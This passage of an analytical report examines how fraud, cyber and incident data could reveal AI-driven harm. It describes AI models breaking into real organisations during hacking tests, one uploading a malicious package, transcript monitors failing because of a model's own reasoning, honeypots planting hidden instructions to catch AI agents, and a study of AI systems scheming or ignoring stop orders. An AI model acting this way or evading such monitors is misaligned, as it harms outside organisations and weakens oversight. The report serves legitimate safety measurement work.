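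The FTC's count also depends on who contributes. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, nearly 180 sources feed its database, including other government agencies. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that the FTC added 70 sources in 2025. The FBI's centre is one of the contributors, so treating the two sets of complaints as independent would count some victims twice. Nobody has an accurate federal total, according to Orrick's *GAO reports continuing lack of agency coordination to combat fraud* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended a government-wide estimate but says the FBI disagreed.

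Harm can also rise without a rise in the number of reports. In 2024 the number of reports to the FTC was stable, but losses rose by 25%. The share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%.

Banks can file suspicious activity reports even when victims don't come forward. But a bank must first find the activity suspicious, and it generally doesn't have to report anything under $5,000. A transfer that the customer willingly approved may not look suspicious, and it may also be below that threshold.

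UK Finance counts only confirmed cases with a loss, and counts each card or account separately. It records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which for investment and romance scams can be years after the first payment, so some of the harm in the 2025 figures began before that year. Victims of bank-transfer scams may also be reporting more often because they are more likely to get their money back. Under rules that began in October 2024, they have recovered 88% of the money they lost, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), compared with 61% in UK Finance's figures for 2024. More reporting could explain part of the 7% rise in these cases in 2025.

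### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The FBI had not counted AI-related complaints before, so there is no baseline, and a rise in 2026 could partly reflect greater awareness of AI.

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, so it can produce both false positives and false negatives. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund would get the label even if a person wrote every message. The label would also miss a victim who sent money to a cloned voice without suspecting that it was cloned.

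These complaints are also too few to noticeably change the total. They average 61 a day, out of about 2,760. Even if complaints were independent of one another, an alert set to give one false alarm every 100 days would need about 120 extra complaints in a day to trigger. Doubling the AI-related complaints would add only about half that number, so the total would still look normal.

Victims have little evidence of whether a scammer used AI. A fluent message could come from AI, a skilled writer or a template. Scammers often use cloned voices in calls about a supposed emergency, and the phone line removes some of the detail that might expose the cloning. The most revealing evidence would be one offender holding thousands of conversations at once, but each victim sees only one. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each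 target.

It also argues that many victims don't recognise AI, because AI-related losses were only $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. The conclusion is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, since some of the other scams may not have used AI.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, the same ratio as in the report's estimate for all online crime. This scaling accounts for victims who never file a complaint, but not for those who file one without knowing that AI was involved.

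### Old scams in larger numbers

AI can raise losses without making any single case look new. For one kind of scam,

losses = offenders × people each one contacts × share who pay × average payment

Suppose 100 offenders each contact 50 people a week, and 1% of those people pay £2,000. The offenders take £100,000 from 50 victims each week. If AI lets each offender contact 500 people a week, the weekly total rises to £500,000 from 250 victims, even if the share who pay falls by half. Any of those 250 case files could look like one of the original 50. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) summarises anecdotal feedback from British payment firms in similar terms, as growing sophistication rather than fundamental change.

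UK card fraud resembles this pattern, but nearly three quarters of the fall in the average loss since 2016 came before the public had tools like ChatGPT. Criminals used stolen card details for remote purchases in 3.2 million cases in 2025, 13% more than the year before, while the average loss fell to £132. The average had been £300 in 2016 and £178 in 2022. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to one-time passcodes and other security checks. People also spend more by card than they used to, and card fraud fell from 6.0p per £100 spent in 2024 to 5.7p in 2025.

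Bank-transfer scams are a better candidate, since losses rose by 19% to £576 million. The consumer group Which? (2026) says the increase shows that AI-driven scams are growing more sophisticated. Losses to investment scams reached a record £221.5 million, and these scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's data. But losses to criminals who impersonated banks, the police or other organisations fell to their lowest since 2020, even though voice cloning should make those scams easier. Better checks on payees may have outweighed any help the criminals got from AI, but it's impossible to separate the two effects using the totals alone.

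### Signs that could serve as syndromes

A health department can count fevers before it knows the disease. Fraud analysts could similarly count signs that AI might change:

| Sign | What to count | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Language quality | Share of reported scam messages with spelling or grammar errors | Better translation software, copied templates |
| Volume per offender | Victims linked to one phone number, device or receiving account | More staff, or offenders who switch accounts less often |
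| Similar scripts across banks | Complaints that tell the same story | Gangs that sell or copy scripts |
| Failed identity checks | Suspected fake faces or documents per 1,000 account applications | New checking software |

Identity checks come closest to providing direct evidence of AI use in fraud. A bank knows how many applications it received, and it can catch a fake before anyone loses money. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals who use deepfakes to open accounts.

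But a count of failed checks can fall when the fakes improve. If criminals submit 1,000 fakes and the bank catches 90%, it records 900. If they later submit 1,500 better ones and it catches half, it records 750, while the number it misses rises from 100 to 750. The bank would also need to monitor new accounts for later signs of fraud.

Scam attempts may give earlier warning than losses. BioCatch reported a 62% increase in scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions in 2025. However, the figure depends on what BioCatch's software classes as an attempt, and the company sells that software.

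### A break in the deepfake record

Abraham and colleagues looked for a lasting rise in deepfake incidents, using 296 cases from March 2017 to September 2025. The cases are not limited to fraud (one is a deepfake of the singer Taylor Swift), and they come from a database that relies largely on news reports. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and exposure, the team dated the rise to March 2022.

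They first modelled the number of incidents expected each month:

log(expected incidents) = constant + time + time² + media attention + log(exposure)

The team measured media attention by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". It measured exposure by the stars, or bookmarks, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. The team then compared the actual counts with the counts the model predicted, and used an algorithm to divide the results into periods with different average levels. A penalty for each additional period kept the algorithm from splitting the series at every random fluctuation.

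The media adjustment is uncertain. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the p-value was 0.12. A notorious deepfake also prompts people to search for "deepfake", so the adjustment may remove some real harm.

The evidence for the year's lead over the raw counts is weaker still. The five years before March 2022 had only about 14 incidents. With a lower penalty, the algorithm found changes in October 2021 and January 2023, but none in March 2022. Incidents rose from 0.3 to 0.7 a month in October 2021, and to 6.7 a month in January 2023. Between those dates, adjusted risk was no higher than in 2017 to 2020. It clearly rose only in January 2023, when the raw counts also surged. The March 2022 date may be a compromise between the two changes.

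The team also found the date in hindsight, using data up to September 2025. Suppose an analyst in late 2021 knew that the usual rate was 0.3 incidents a month, and set an alarm on the total for the next 12 months with a 1% chance of a false alert. If the rate rose to 0.7, the alarm would have had about a one in three chance of going off. On the adjusted series, no month reached two standard deviations above the baseline, so an alarm set at that level would never have gone off.

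### Why GitHub stars are a poor denominator

Giving a GitHub project a star takes one click and shows interest rather than use. Criminals can download a tool without starring it, and a paid voice-cloning service may have no GitHub page at all. If incidents and stars both double, the rate adjusted for stars stays the same. But if criminal use grew by only half over that period, incidents per use would have risen by a third, and if use quadrupled, incidents per use would have fallen by half.

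The 2025 trend depends on the choice of denominator. February to September had 13.2 incidents a month, about twice the average for the previous two years, but adjusted risk fell almost to its long-run average because the number of stars, the denominator, had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal or the denominator just grew faster than the number of incidents.

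The index covers eight tools chosen from those most popular in December 2025, so it may leave out tools that criminals once used and later abandoned. Its scale also runs only from 10 to 100, so it can show at most tenfold growth, even if the weighted number of stars grew a hundredfold.

The date of the main break depended on how quickly stars lost their weight. It fell in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and in September 2021 in a rerun with the original 24 months. The level was higher after the break in every version, which supports a lasting change but not a precise date. All versions used the same stars, so they don't test whether stars are a suitable measure.

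The explanation for the date is also doubtful. The study links March 2022 to the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its own list of tools dates the "viral explosion" set off by Roop to 2023. For autonomous vehicles, the study used miles driven, a much firmer denominator. The nearest equivalents for scams might be calls carried, messages sent or account applications received.

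### Offenders who stay below the threshold

An offender can learn about a bank's limits by trying several amounts, seeing which go through and then staying just below the lowest that fails. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, which UK Finance says makes the larger ones harder to detect. In effect, the offender deliberately changes the payment history that the bank uses to judge what is normal for that customer.

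Offenders also move to scams that the controls don't cover. In 2020, more than half of UK losses to bank-transfer scams came from payments that criminals had diverted from a genuine payee. By 2025, that share was under a quarter, and most losses came from scams such as fake investments, in which the victim meant to pay the criminal. A bank that monitored only diverted payments would have seen steady improvement while total losses reached their highest since 2021.

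Some signs are easier to fake than others. An offender can put spelling mistakes back into a message, or ask an AI model to vary the script. Offenders would find it harder to do without bank accounts that can receive the money, so links between victims and receiving accounts may stay useful for longer. Banks could also vary their thresholds at random, so that offenders would learn less from each test payment.

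### What banks gain by sharing data

Pooling scam reports across banks can reveal a rise too small for any one bank to notice, which can limit the harm even if the offender knows the alert threshold. Suppose 50 banks each receive 100 scam reports a day, and an offender adds five victims a day at each. If thresholds are set to give one false alert per 100 days, each bank has only about a 4% chance of an alert that day. If reports are independent, the offender would have to cut the total number of victims from 250 to about 35 a day to have the same chance of triggering an alert in the pooled data.

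Sharing details of individual cases can reveal patterns that pooled totals don't show. If forty banks each have one customer who paid the same account, none of them can see the pattern until they compare account numbers. But legal restrictions can limit this sharing between US banks, as witnesses told a congressional hearing covered in PYMNTS's *Bankers Tell Lawmakers Fraud Is Growing Faster Than Defenses*.

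Intelligence sharing has produced modest results in Britain so far. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, saving an estimated £4.9 million, or about 0.4% of that year's losses. In a more promising test with a major online platform, shared intelligence increased the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Two thirds of UK bank-transfer scams begin online, so platforms may see a campaign before any bank does.

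Shared messages could also help investigators look for AI. One victim's conversation may read as though a person wrote it, but one person would struggle to manage forty conversations by hand in the same hour, all following the same plan in different words. A well-staffed scam centre could still do it.

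## What can cyber data show about AI-driven attacks and accidents?

A company may never find out that an intruder copied its data, because the originals stay in place, whereas a fraud victim usually notices the missing money eventually. Analysts of cyber attacks therefore also use data that don't depend on a victim noticing, such as lists of software flaws and automatic sensor records of attacks.

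### Five streams and their delays

| Stream | What it counts | Delay | AI-related change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded vulnerabilities | Security flaws with a public identification number, called a CVE | Often weeks or months after discovery, because finders give the supplier time to prepare a fix | AI tools that find more flaws, or AI-written code that contains more |
| Lists of exploited flaws | Recorded flaws that someone has seen attackers use | Days to years after the first attack | Attackers who exploit more flaws, or exploit them sooner |
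| Breach notifications | Break-ins that organisations have discovered and must report | Days after discovery, which can itself take months or years | More successful break-ins |
| Decoy systems (honeypots) | Attempts to enter computers that have no real users | Seconds | Intruders that behave like AI agents |
| Traffic to unused internet addresses | Connection attempts to addresses with no computer behind them | Seconds | More scanning, or new patterns of scanning |

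Legal deadlines shorten only part of the delay in breach notifications, because they start only after someone has found the break-in. European data-protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and US listed companies have four business days to report an incident once they decide it is material.

Decoys and unused internet addresses provide data almost at once. No customer has a reason to contact them, so analysts don't have to separate attacks from ordinary business traffic, though they still have to filter out a huge amount of routine scanning by criminals, researchers and search engines. These sensors also miss an attacker who targets one company directly.

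Cyber data are better at showing what attackers want than what tools they use. In January 2026, the security company GreyNoise detected a campaign probing more than 70 AI models, according to Security Boulevard. The campaign targeted AI systems, but the attackers may have used ordinary scripts rather than AI.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in recorded vulnerabilities to AI, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, as reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026).

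A count of recorded flaws depends on two things:

recorded flaws = flaws that exist × share that people find and report

Suppose the world's software contains a million unknown flaws, and researchers find and report 5% of them in a year, producing 50,000 records. If AI tools help them find 10%, the count doubles to 100,000 even though the software has no more flaws than before. Software may even become safer if suppliers fix the flaws before attackers find them. But the count would also double if AI-written code doubled the number of flaws and researchers still found 5%.

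The age of the faulty code could help separate the two explanations. AI coding tools cannot have caused a flaw in a line that somebody wrote in 2015, so a surge made up mostly of old flaws would suggest that people were searching harder. An excess of flaws in code less than a year old would be more worrying. Analysts would then need to know how much new code there was and whether researchers had been searching it more than old code.

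### Number, share and speed

Most recorded flaws are never used in an attack, so the total is a poor measure of harm. The number of exploited flaws shows how many different openings attackers are using. The share helps a company judge whether a newly recorded flaw is likely to be one of them, and the speed of exploitation determines how long the company has to install a fix. These measures can move separately, as in this invented example:

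| What changes | Recorded | Exploited | Share | Typical time from disclosure to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50,000 | 700 | 1.4% | 30 days |
| Researchers find twice as many flaws | 100,000 | 700 | 0.7% | 30 days |
| Attackers also exploit twice as many | 100,000 | 1,400 | 1.4% | 30 days |
| Attackers only get faster | 50,000 | 700 | 1.4% | 5 days |

VulnCheck's figures for 2026 look most like the third row. Clubic reports that the share of flaws being exploited has stayed near 1.4%. Since the total number of flaws has doubled, attackers are using about twice as many. If researchers alone had become more active, the share should have fallen by half.

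Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities also rose. Greig reports 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. If the exploited flaws were independent of one another, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google put the growth at almost 100%, perhaps because Google compared the same months of each year.

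The two companies report the same trend but very different counts. VulnCheck's share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws by mid-November, or roughly 130 a month, more than seven times Google's rate. A team that switched from one list to the other would see a huge rise or fall even if attacks had not changed. Searching harder for attacks can also inflate the lists, since a flaw is added only when somebody notices an attack that uses it. Each flaw counts once, however many companies are attacked through it, so the lists can miss a large rise in victims.

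AI-discovered flaws seem to be exploited less often than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping those who look for flaws more than those who exploit them. The 1% may rise, because most of these flaws are recent and attackers have had little time to use them. For example, if attackers eventually exploited 2% of all flaws but took more than six months to get to half of those, at most 1% of a batch less than six months old would have been exploited.

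Measures of how quickly attackers exploit flaws have a similar bias. Any flaw published last month that is already known to have been exploited was exploited within weeks, so the typical delay will look short even if nothing has changed. A fairer measure is the share of each month's flaws that attackers exploit within 30 days of publication, counting only months that ended at least 30 days ago. Suppose 10,000 flaws are published each month and attackers normally exploit 50 of them within 30 days. An alarm set to give one false alert per 100 months would go off when the count was about 17 above normal. It could therefore detect a rise of a third in a single month, but only 30 days or more after that month ended.

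Attackers' use of AI would probably show first in faster exploitation of vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that suppliers have already disclosed and fixed, rather than to a large number of previously unknown flaws. One of its analysts told Greig it was "possible" that attackers found AI more useful for exploiting disclosed flaws. That explanation is reasonable, but the counts cannot confirm it.

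Google identified a specific criminal use of AI by investigating one group. In May 2026 the company said it had disrupted an attempt to exploit a previously unknown flaw with AI's help, according to O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, draws partly on the company's work helping organisations after break-ins.

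Counting attack code posted online is no easy substitute. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 such posts and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% faster than in 2025. Fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a high-profile flaw, but VulnCheck most often rejects posts because they contain no attack code. An alarm based on the raw number of posts would therefore mostly measure how much people were writing.

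### Can a decoy recognise an AI agent?

A decoy system can test intruders for signs of AI. It can contain a hidden instruction that a language model might follow and a simple script would ignore. It can also display an unexpected question and time the reply, since an AI agent may answer faster than a person could type.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, tried both in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025). Over about three months, its decoys recorded 8.1 million hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a million would also have produced about eight. But a script is unlikely to obey a hidden instruction by accident, so some of the eight may well have been real agents. Even if the test caught only one agent in five, there would have been 40, still only about one in 200,000 attempts. The trial predates the much more capable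 agents of 2026, so its results don't show what share of attempts come from agents now.

An estimate of that share needs both error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a decoy network records 100,000 visits and flags 300 of them as AI agents. If the test catches 60% of agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of other visitors, the estimate is about 330 agents, but it falls to zero if the test wrongly flags 0.3%. Researchers can measure the share of agents the test catches by sending their own to the decoy, but they can't be sure that criminals' agents behave the same way.

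For early warning, a team could watch for changes in the flagged share without knowing the true number of AI intruders. A rise would be informative as long as the error rates stayed constant, but they might change because newer models may learn to ignore planted instructions. The flagged share could then fall while the number of AI intruders grew.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Tests that went wrong in 2026 provide better evidence of whether organisations notice an AI intruder, because the developers have records of what their models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection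 open. Models from Meta and Google also entered other companies' systems in tests run by Irregular, the outside firm that ran Anthropic's tests.

AI was a direct cause of all these break-ins. The table adds an OpenAI case for comparison.

| Developer | When the break-in happened | How it came to light | Delay until discovery | Had the organisation noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | Anthropic searched its records and found them on 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | No, according to Anthropic |
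| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic found records in August that its first search had missed | Six to eight months | Not stated |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | Irregular told the developers concerned in late July | 8 to 13 weeks | Not reported |
| Meta, one company | Not reported | Meta blamed an error by Irregular | Unknown | Not reported |
| OpenAI, one company | July 2026 | The victim, Hugging Face, detected it | Days | Yes, and it recognised an AI agent |

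Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the organisations affected by its first three incidents had not detected the activity, but Anthropic had managed to reach only two of them at the time. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google made sure its three victims knew about the hacks, which leaves open whether any of them knew already.

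A Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Nobody learned from the removal that an AI model had made the package, so the case would have looked like a routine removal.

### One alarm led to the other discoveries

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure reports that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

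That disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its test records on 23 July. It found three incidents the next day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular had not known about the misconfiguration. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports Irregular's later statement that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), and Google confirmed its own on 18 September, both after news outlets had reported the cases.

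So one victim's alarm seems to have led, step by step, to the discovery of break-ins at other organisations, some of them months old. A rise in the total number of incidents played no part. Health departments find further patients in a similar way after one confirmed case, by asking who else ate at the same restaurant, though here the shared source was a testing environment.

Hugging Face's detection system may explain why the company noticed an intrusion when others didn't. The system used language models to sort through security records and raised the alarm by linking several signals, according to SecurityBrief UK, which makes it a working example of signal fusion inside one company. The intrusion also generated more than 17,000 recorded events, which may have made it easier to notice. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*, an automated summary, dates it to 9–13 July.

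Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the safety guardrails of leading AI models blocked some of the investigators' analysis requests because the requests involved malware, so Hugging Face used another model, GLM.

The five public streams would probably have shown little. Claude used basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords, which lists of software flaws usually leave out. Organisations could not send notifications about break-ins they hadn't noticed. Sensors on unused addresses might have recorded scans by one of the models, which scanned about 9,000 targets. If it had chosen them at random and the sensors covered one address in 1,000, they would have received about nine probes among millions of others.

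There were also far too few incidents to trigger an alert based on monthly counts. The table contains nine break-ins over about seven months. If a regulator normally received 300 breach notifications a month and set its alert threshold to produce one false alert per 100 months, it would take about 40 extra notifications in one month to trigger an alert. The nine break-ins would not have triggered one even if all had been reported in the same month.

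### Searching the developers' own records

A developer can find these incidents in its records of the model's actions, but only if it searches the right records. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident because it left out the set of records containing it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

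The four incidents consisted of seven runs, so only about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts belonged to a known serious case. People could not have read all the flagged transcripts. It is encouraging that the search succeeded with the four known incidents, but we can't tell from this how many unknown ones Claude might have missed.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged the first three incidents. In the PyPI case, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another case, the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model had not written that it had caused harm. A monitor that relies on what a model writes about its own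 actions can therefore fail when the model is wrong about them.

Other monitors were more sensitive. Classifiers built to stop users from misusing Claude flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three incidents. But Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests, where they would constantly flag work the model is supposed to do.

These records also don't cover criminals who run a freely available model on a private computer, because the developer has no transcript to search. In developers' own tests, though, outgoing internet connections are a much simpler signal than the model's reasoning. A test that should have no internet access has a baseline of zero connections, so a single one is enough for an alert. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

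## Do AI incident reports supply the missing signal?

Most counts of outages, frauds and break-ins don't record whether AI played a part. Every entry in a collection of AI incidents involves AI, but an event gets in only if somebody noticed AI's role and wrote about it.

### How a failure gets into a database

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them. Human editors check the submissions and combine articles about the same event. By mid-2026 they had recorded 1,460 incidents.

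The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and events that are neither. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

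The monitor is larger partly because it counts some events more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after a death can therefore add a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. An alarm based on the raw matches would have responded to a nearly tenfold rise when there were only two more cases.

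An event must pass six stages to enter either database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI's role, keep a record and pass it on to someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up for the database and judged to be within its scope. If half the events reaching each stage passed it, only one in 64 would be included. A shocking chatbot reply passes easily, but a payment failure caused by AI-written code is probably lost at the second stage, because the engineer who fixes it has no reason to call it an AI failure.

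The count therefore mixes the three factors from the first section:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share recorded

The number of recorded AI incidents can rise even as each use becomes safer. If use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter, and the share of incidents recorded rises by a third, the count doubles. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, so analysts often can't group them by tool.

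### A test against compulsory crash reports

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report any collision to the state within ten days, and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check how well news-based data follow the real number of collisions. They took the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and compared the monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025 with the state's. (The study gives this period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.)

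The correlation between the news-based counts and collisions was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. The counts therefore accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Late reporting doesn't explain the poor match. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months, the correlation never rose above 0.20, which could still be chance.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two sources put 15.3% of months in the same phase. Some of those matches would happen by luck, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa:

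kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two sets of labels always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Given how often each phase appeared in each source, 9.7% of months would match by chance:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06

Part of this poor result comes from the labels. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, so those months were assigned to a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The collision data never fell into that phase, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is still very low.

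Finally, the researchers looked for lasting changes in both series, with the same algorithm as in their deepfake study:

| Source | Dates of detected changes |
|---|---|
| Collision reports | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |
| News-based incidents | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |

Two of the three news-based dates fall in the same month as a change in the collision data. Random dates would match this well only about once in 90 tries, so the news record does contain some information. But three of the five changes in the collision data had no matching news-based date, including one that the study links to the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise, which received heavy news coverage.

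The test may be slightly unfair to the database. Compulsory reports include minor collisions that no journalist would cover, and the 75 incidents seem to include some outside California and some involving Teslas, which human drivers were supervising. But self-driving cars should be an easy case for a news-based record, because anyone who sees a robotaxi crash knows that AI was driving, and a news-based count of failed payments would probably do much worse.

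The mileage figures show why incident counts need to be adjusted for exposure. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of news-reported incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than greater danger. However, the fall in the rate has a p-value of 0.27, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

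### Could expert readers do better?

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can find what the statistics miss. They read the incident reports, excluding Teslas and cases outside California, and looked for signs that a company had expanded or withdrawn. They chose three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash that led Cruise to leave the market. They say they identified two of the most important changes in the collision data this way.

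The three dates match the changes only loosely. The 2016 date falls before the comparison begins. The other two presumably correspond to the changes in December 2021 and August 2023, which came six months and two months before them, respectively. About 43% of the months in the comparison fall within six months after one of the five changes, so two dates picked at random would both fall that close after a change nearly one time in five.

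The demonstration also wasn't blinded. The study describes no panel of experts, only the researchers' own reading. The researchers deliberately left out company safety reports, but they had the collision data and already knew what had happened to Cruise. In a fair test, several experts would read the news reports one month at a time and commit to a judgement before seeing the collision data. The test would also count how often the experts reported a change that had not happened.

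Expert review should still help, though only with incidents that someone has reported. New York's health department also had people review its alerts, and a person reading incident reports can tell a new robotaxi service from a run of unrelated crashes.

### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with one narrow question, then estimating harm and exposure from whatever sources exist. In their main example, they asked how often a chatbot encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where US users sought support about either.

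Nobody publishes that number, so the researchers estimated it mostly from figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that about 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

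| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

The framework labels a harm "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is not falling. It labels this case "mitigating" because use grew while harm per use fell, even though the number of bad replies rose by two thirds. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, the label was "mitigating" 58.6% of the time, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

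The improvement is based entirely on OpenAI's own tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so the fall from 60% to 33% would remain even if their estimate of the number of users were far off. The fall could disappear if other companies' chatbots had not improved, or if real conversations went worse than the test ones.

Incident databases contributed very little to these estimates. In the AI Incident Database, the number of relevant entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the harm count rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries made broad claims about large numbers of users or chatbots.

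This method can help a regulator judge a harm it already knows about. It is less suited to early warning because it compares whole periods (here, calendar years) and can miss a spike within one. The researchers also could not use it to classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, two of the problems most relevant to fraud and cyber data, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported.

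### Searching public posts for AI misbehaviour

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, bypassed the news and searched the social network X for posts in which people shared evidence of an AI system misbehaving. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that an AI system's developers or users don't want. The search also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction to stop. It covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

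| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts with matching words and an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates and experiments | 698 |

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.77 between the model and the human consensus and 0.70 between the two human reviewers. This is good agreement, but the researchers had chosen the posts, so the test doesn't show how many false positives remain among the 698.

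The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, possibly relevant posts rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by 1.3, so growth in general discussion can't explain the whole increase. Most of the rise came in the last month. There were about 2 incidents a day in the first month, 3.6 over the next 88 days, and 10 in the last month, around the time several companies released new models for agents. Almost any usual alarm would have detected a jump of that size.

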